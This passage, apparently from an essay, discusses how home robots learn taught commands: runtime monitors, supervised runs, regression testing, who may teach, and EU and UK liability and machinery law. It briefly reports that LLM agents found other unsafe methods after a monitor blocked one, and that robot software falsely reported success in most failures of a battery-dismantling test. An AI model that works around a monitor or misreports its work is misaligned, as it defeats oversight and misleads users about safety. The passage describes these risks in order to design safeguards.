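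Policies have no written program to check, so they need a different approach. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), the policy generates several short movements, and the method selects the one that should make the most progress on the task. The method can then adjust that movement to satisfy a rule that engineers added after training, such as staying out of an unsafe area.

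Every monitor also sometimes stops the robot when nothing is wrong. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a study of monitors that detect when a simulated policy is failing and reset it. Even if a monitor caught every failure instantly, the unnecessary resets would outweigh its benefit once false alarms occurred more than about 2% to 3% of the time. A real monitor with a false-alarm rate of 7.25% did worse than no monitor. For a hot pan, a household would probably accept more false alarms than that, since a missed failure might cause a burn.

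Stopping can also be unsafe. If the monitor halts "wash" between the two TOGGLEs, the tap stays on. If a robot holding a hot pan freezes beside a child, it has obeyed the rule about driving, but the child can still reach the pan. Each taught command therefore needs a safe way to stop, such as turning off the water or putting the pan on the nearest heatproof surface, and the monitor must allow those actions after it has blocked the rest.

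Blocking an action can also lead a language model to choose another bad one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that software agents sometimes found other unsafe methods after a monitor blocked the direct one. A robot stopped from carrying the pan past someone might slide it along the counter instead. After a serious violation, the robot should probably ask its user rather than let the planner try again.

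### Watching the first runs

Some faults show up only on the real robot, so someone should be present for the first few runs and able to stop it. Li and colleagues describe an example from robotic endoscopy in their survey. Recorded data had seemed to support a combination of controllers, but on the physical robot all 16 insertion attempts ended in an emergency stop. A coding agent then revised the software using results that people had labelled, and success rose from 2 to 17 out of 21 attempts.

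A home robot could carry out a newly taught command slowly and pause before any step that is hard to undo, such as pouring. The user's approval should apply only to the steps they watched. A system for physics experiments with trapped ions works this way. It lets a script control the equipment only with a token tied to the script's exact contents, which the system issues after a simulated run or an operator's approval. If a household robot did the same, editing "wash" would cancel the approval, and the user would again supervise the next run.

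The user should inspect the mug rather than rely on the robot's report. In one test of software controlling a robot that dismantled electric-car batteries, 11 of the 13 failures were false reports of success, in which screws recorded as removed were still in place.

Supervised runs can reveal a missing step or a plate over the drain. They are less likely to reveal problems that depend on something absent that day, such as a visiting toddler, or rare failures, which a few successful runs do little to rule out.

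### Testing old commands and undoing lessons

After someone changes a command, the robot should repeat older tasks as regression tests, as LRLL and LYRA do. Skill2Real, another system in the survey by Li and colleagues, accepts an update to its skills only if 25 trial runs from new starting points support it. A household robot could save the starting scene whenever a command succeeds. If its user later asks for a lighter grip, the robot could use the saved scenes to simulate every chore that uses the grip overnight.

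These tests can find a missing step or a function call that no longer works. They would catch the slipping casserole dish only if the simulation had the right weight and friction. The software that decides whether a run passed can also be wrong. An audit of seven simulation benchmarks found 22 bugs, and one checker counted a bottle that had fallen off the table as placed in a bin.

If a test fails, the user needs to be able to undo the change. SHRIMP stores each edited plan under the plan it came from, so people can return to an earlier version and try something else. Undoing a change is straightforward when plans are separate, but harder in SkillComposer, which relearns its reusable skills after every accepted program. Deleting one program could change which skills the language model can use for unrelated requests, so the regression tests should also run after an undo.

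Going back to an earlier version also restores the fault that led to the change. With the old grip, the robot holds the casserole dish safely but cracks eggs again. A version history should therefore record why the user made each correction, so that six months later, someone can see that the lighter grip was meant to protect eggs before undoing it.

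## Who may teach the robot and who answers for the result

Several people usually talk to a home robot, and a robot on a hospital ward may take requests from dozens. Most experiments on teaching by decomposition gave each robot one teacher at a time, so they offer little guidance on whose lessons a robot should accept. The maker could let a single owner do all the teaching, rank users so that some can overrule others, keep each person's lessons separate, or pool everyone's lessons, as Voxelurn did.

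### Three lessons that test the rules

Suppose a seven-year-old teaches the robot to "give the dog a treat" by taking chocolate from a low cupboard and putting it in the dog's bowl. The robot can do every step safely, but chocolate is poisonous to dogs. In another home, a weekend guest teaches "clear the table" as putting everything in the dishwasher, including a hand-painted mug that the dishwasher would ruin. In a third, Ana teaches "tidy up" as putting everything in cupboards, but Ben wants his papers in piles on the desk, where he can find them.

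| Arrangement | The child's lesson | The guest's lesson | Two meanings of "tidy up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | The robot refuses it | The robot refuses it | Only the owner's meaning counts |
| Ranked users | It waits for a parent's approval | It waits for approval, or expires when the guest leaves | The higher-ranked person wins, and equals are stuck |
| Separate lessons | It works when the child gives the command | It works until the guest leaves | Each person gets their own meaning |
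| Shared set | It works for everyone | It stays after the guest has gone | The newer lesson replaces the older one, unless the robot asks |

Separate lessons don't settle the argument over "tidy up", because Ana and Ben share a living room. When Ana gives the command, the robot still puts Ben's papers in a cupboard. They disagree about the papers more than about the words, so Ben needs a way to tell the robot to leave his papers alone, whoever gives the command. Separate lessons don't protect the dog either, because the child's private command still makes the robot open the same cupboard.

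A robot therefore needs rules about who may define a command and what the command may involve. A workable arrangement would let anyone teach private commands made of low-risk steps, such as moving toys. A responsible adult would have to approve lessons that involve heat, blades, medicines or other people's belongings, and could also decide whether to add them to the shared set. This arrangement would still allow the chocolate lesson unless someone had thought to add feeding pets to the list of restricted activities.

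Living in the house is a poor guide to who should have these permissions. A relief carer who comes for one night may need to teach the robot more urgently than a teenager who lives there. On a ward, a patient might teach the robot "bring my water", which is reasonable until the morning of an operation, when they mustn't drink. The nurse should be able to suspend the command without deleting it. Since the nurse's shift will end before the restriction does, the permission should belong to the role and pass to the next nurse.

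Permission to teach the robot new commands shouldn't include permission to change commands that other people taught it. If a guest redefines "pick up gently", the robot could save the guest's version under another name and ask the original teacher whether to adopt it.

All of this, except a fully shared set of commands, depends on the robot identifying the speaker. A mistake does little harm if the robot only picks the wrong meaning of "tidy up", but it is serious if the robot accepts a child's approval as a parent's. For risky lessons, a confirmation on the adult's phone would be safer than a spoken "yes".

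### Sharing lessons between households

If one family has taught its robot to fold a fitted sheet, other families would probably like to use the command without teaching it themselves. Sharing also produces evidence of reliability much faster, since three hundred households could collect as many clean runs in a day as one household could in about ten months. But the result would be an average, so "wash" might still fail every time in a home with an unusual tap. The result would also be worthless if the robots reported failures as successes.

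A faulty lesson spreads as easily as a good one. A command that fails 1% of the time causes three or four failures a year in a home that uses it daily, but about 100 failures a day across 10,000 such homes. Sharing a lesson also separates it from the home where it was taught. The original teacher may know that the tap must be off at the start, but the family that downloads the lesson doesn't.

A maker can limit the damage by releasing lessons gradually. If a fault appears in 1% of homes, a trial in ten randomly chosen homes has about a 10% chance of including an affected one, while a trial in 300 has about a 95% chance. The maker must also be able to withdraw a lesson from every robot that has received it, which is easier with a stored function than with a retrained policy.

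Somebody might also share a harmful lesson on purpose, and a shared library would let one person reach thousands of homes. Makers can reduce this risk by checking who contributed a lesson, reviewing it before release and preventing any lesson from changing the robot's fixed safety limits. Lessons can also contain private information. A routine for fetching medicine shows what someone takes and where they keep it, so the robot should ask before sending it anywhere.

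### The maker or the teacher

If a robot taught to wash a mug puts a laptop in the sink, the mistake comes from the maker's software, since the user never mentioned laptops. The maker also chose to sell a robot that learns from untrained people. Unlike the user, it can test the learning process in many homes, build in limits and spread the cost of accidents across its customers.

The user seems to bear more of the responsibility when the harm comes from the lesson itself. Someone who teaches the robot to carry boiling soup through a room where a baby crawls knows about the baby, and the maker doesn't. Makers who had to pay for every bad lesson might also stop letting users teach their robots, and careful users would lose a useful function because of careless users.

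On a middle view, responsibility depends on the limits and warnings the maker supplied. If the robot can detect a baby on the floor, the maker should have made it stop, whatever the owner taught it. If the maker clearly warned that the robot can't detect a baby, and the owner taught the route anyway, the owner bears more of the responsibility.

This is the most convincing of the three, but only if warnings come last. Otherwise a maker could replace an expensive limit with a cheap warning, which users would soon stop reading if it appeared after every lesson. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets this order for machines in general. Makers must first design out or minimise hazards, then add protective measures, and finally inform users of the remaining risks.

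### EU product liability from December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, under wording corrected in May 2026. Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 directive.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the instructions, reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. What a robot learns after sale can therefore affect its maker's liability. But learning is one circumstance among several, and an accident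 after a bad lesson doesn't in itself make the robot defective.

The maker has a defence if the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market, but not if the defect is due to software within its control. Control includes changes by others that the maker authorises, and the maker also has control whenever it can supply software updates. Selling a robot with a teaching function looks a lot like authorising others to teach it, so the defence may not cover a command taught a year after the robot went on the market.

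Even so, the European Union's directive doesn't mention lessons given by users. A court would have to decide whether a stored list of steps is software, a result of the robot's ability to learn, or the way its owner used it. Either of the first two readings would help the injured person. Under the third, the maker could argue that the robot was sound and the owner misused it, though the maker would still have to account for uses it could have foreseen.

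If a defect and a bad lesson together caused the injury, the outcome depends on who gave the lesson and who got hurt:

| Who gave the lesson | Who got hurt | Can a court reduce the maker's liability? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | The owner | Yes, if the owner was at fault |
| The owner | A visitor | No |
| The owner's young child | The owner | Yes, if the child's conduct counts as fault |
| A stranger, through a shared library | The owner | No, unless the owner was also at fault |

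The visitor can recover the full amount from the maker, which may then be able to claim part of it back from the owner under national law. If the robot wasn't defective, the visitor has no claim under the directive and would have to rely on national rules about the owner's negligence.

A contract can't limit the maker's liability to the injured person, so a term making customers responsible for whatever they teach would not defeat a claim under the directive. A clear warning could still affect whether the robot was defective. The directive covers injury, loss of data and damage to property such as a family laptop, but not damage to the robot itself or to property used only for work.

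Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control takes on a manufacturer's liability only if they then supply it or put it into service commercially. Householders who teach their own robots therefore don't become manufacturers. The rule could apply to a company that bought robots, altered them substantially without the maker's consent and sold them on. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might protect a neighbour who gives a lesson away. The exclusion would be less likely to protect a maker that added that lesson to its own library.

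Courts can order either side to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose what was ordered. They must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. This second rule could help someone injured by a robot whose policy was trained on coached runs, since nobody can tell from the policy's weights what it was taught. Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if the robot recorded who taught each command, what it showed that person, and which objects it has since applied the command to.

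The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the robot went on the market, regardless of when someone taught it a command. For a command taught in the ninth year, the right lasts about another year.

### Machinery law and robots that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It certainly covers factory robots, but its coverage of home robots is less clear, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, give washing machines as an example. Whether the regulation applies to a humanoid that does the laundry depends on whether the robot also counts as a household appliance, which is an open question.

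Where it does apply, the maker must assess the hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended "self-evolving behaviour". The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The machine must communicate its planned actions in a way its operators can understand. If its safety systems rely on software, it must be able to record their safety-related decisions and keep those records for a year.

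These rules fit a welding arm that adjusts its own path better than a robot that learns chores from its owner. The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. A policy retrained on coaching probably qualifies, but a list of steps dictated by the user may not, because the user changed the behaviour and the machine only stored it. "Defined task" is also hard to apply, since the purpose of teaching is to add tasks. A maker could define the task as any combination of approved steps within certain limits, but it would then have to assess the hazards of that whole range.

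The passage closest to user teaching covers changes that the machine or its operators make to "settings or rules", including while the machine is learning. The maker must prevent such changes where they could lead to hazardous situations. Operators include anyone who operates or adjusts the machine, so a householder would count. Read broadly, the requirement means the maker has to block every lesson that could become dangerous, which is close to impossible because even "turn on the tap" can flood a kitchen. Read narrowly, it protects the limits of the safety functions, such as a speed cap. One version of the requirement appears in a provision about those limits, which supports the narrow reading, but the European Union repeats it elsewhere without that context. The regulation doesn't settle whether a taught chore is a "rule" in this sense.

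It has even less on who may teach. Its passage on selecting operating modes allows a maker to restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator. That would permit a parental lock on lessons involving the stove, but doesn't require one.

A lesson will rarely count as a substantial modification, which would require a new safety assessment. To count, a change must be one that the maker did not foresee or plan, and it must create or increase a risk that calls for particular kinds of new protective measures. A maker that sells a teaching function has planned for some kinds of lessons. Non-professional users are exempt when they modify their own machine for their own use. A hospital is not exempt, so it should find out which lessons the maker's assessment covers before its staff start teaching.

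Makers also have a practical reason to keep learning out of the safety layer. When machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as detecting people, the maker needs an outside body to take part in the assessment.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which need a new assessment after a substantial modification. But for systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which doesn't yet include this year's amendments. The Commission's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

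When a person teaches a robot what "wash" means, that isn't an automatic adaptation. The provider can plan for people to combine approved steps, but it can't list the combinations in advance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose project had support or input from Apple, Microsoft and others, discusses an example from recruitment software. A personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to change how the software scores applicants, without changing the code or training data. The risks may still change, and it is unclear whether this is a substantial modification. Teaching a robot through its built-in teaching function raises the same problem.

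CERRE also describes a hospital where one system's risk scores feed into others. A planned update makes the first system more accurate, but a later system that raises alarms about patients may get worse, because its designers tested it with the old scores. The arrangement as a whole has changed substantially, though no single system has. Similarly, correcting "pick up gently" can make "clear the table", which relies on it, work less well. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on modifications, which would be a sensible place to address both cases.

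Robots have since come under partly separate rules. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also took machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, points out that how well this works will depend on what that legislation contains.

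The Commission has to carry over the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The exception for planned learning isn't among the provisions it must carry over, so the Machinery Regulation's own definition of substantial modification will probably apply to a robot classed as machinery. The new legislation could state what a maker must do about lessons from users, but the European Union's instructions to the Commission don't specifically require this.

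### Robot safety standards

Standards turn general legal duties into engineering requirements. They are usually voluntary. Under the Machinery Regulation, however, a product that meets a standard officially recognised for this purpose is presumed to comply with the Regulation's requirements, but only those the standard covers.

ISO 10218 is the international standard for industrial robots. Its two parts, one for the robot and one for its installation in a workplace, were both revised in 2025. In this setting, "teaching" means that a trained worker guides the arm through positions with a handheld control. The arm moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second and stops if the worker lets go of a switch. A home robot could use the same speed limit and stop switch for the first run of a new chore, but the standard is written for workplaces where someone has assessed the job beforehand.

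ISO 13482, first published in 2014, is more relevant to home robots. It covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, and deals with hazards such as collisions and wrong decisions by the robot. Software can use it to help judge a new command, as SafeGate does. But the standard relies on the maker to assess the robot's intended tasks, and those won't include chores the owner invents later.

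### The United Kingdom

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the EU's old directive, makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, as the new directive does. But a producer has a defence if the defect didn't exist when it supplied the product, and unlike the new directive, the Act has no exception for software that the producer still controls. A producer therefore has a better chance in Britain than in the EU of arguing that it isn't responsible for a command taught after sale. The injured person could reply that the robot was defective from the start because its learning system let people teach it dangerous commands. The Act doesn't mention teaching, so a court would have to choose between these arguments.

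Machinery law differs within the UK. The Northern Ireland Assembly lists EU machinery rules among those covered by the Windsor Framework, the agreement that keeps some EU product law in force there. Great Britain has its own 2008 regulations, based on the EU's older machinery directive. They were written long before people could buy a robot and teach it household tasks.
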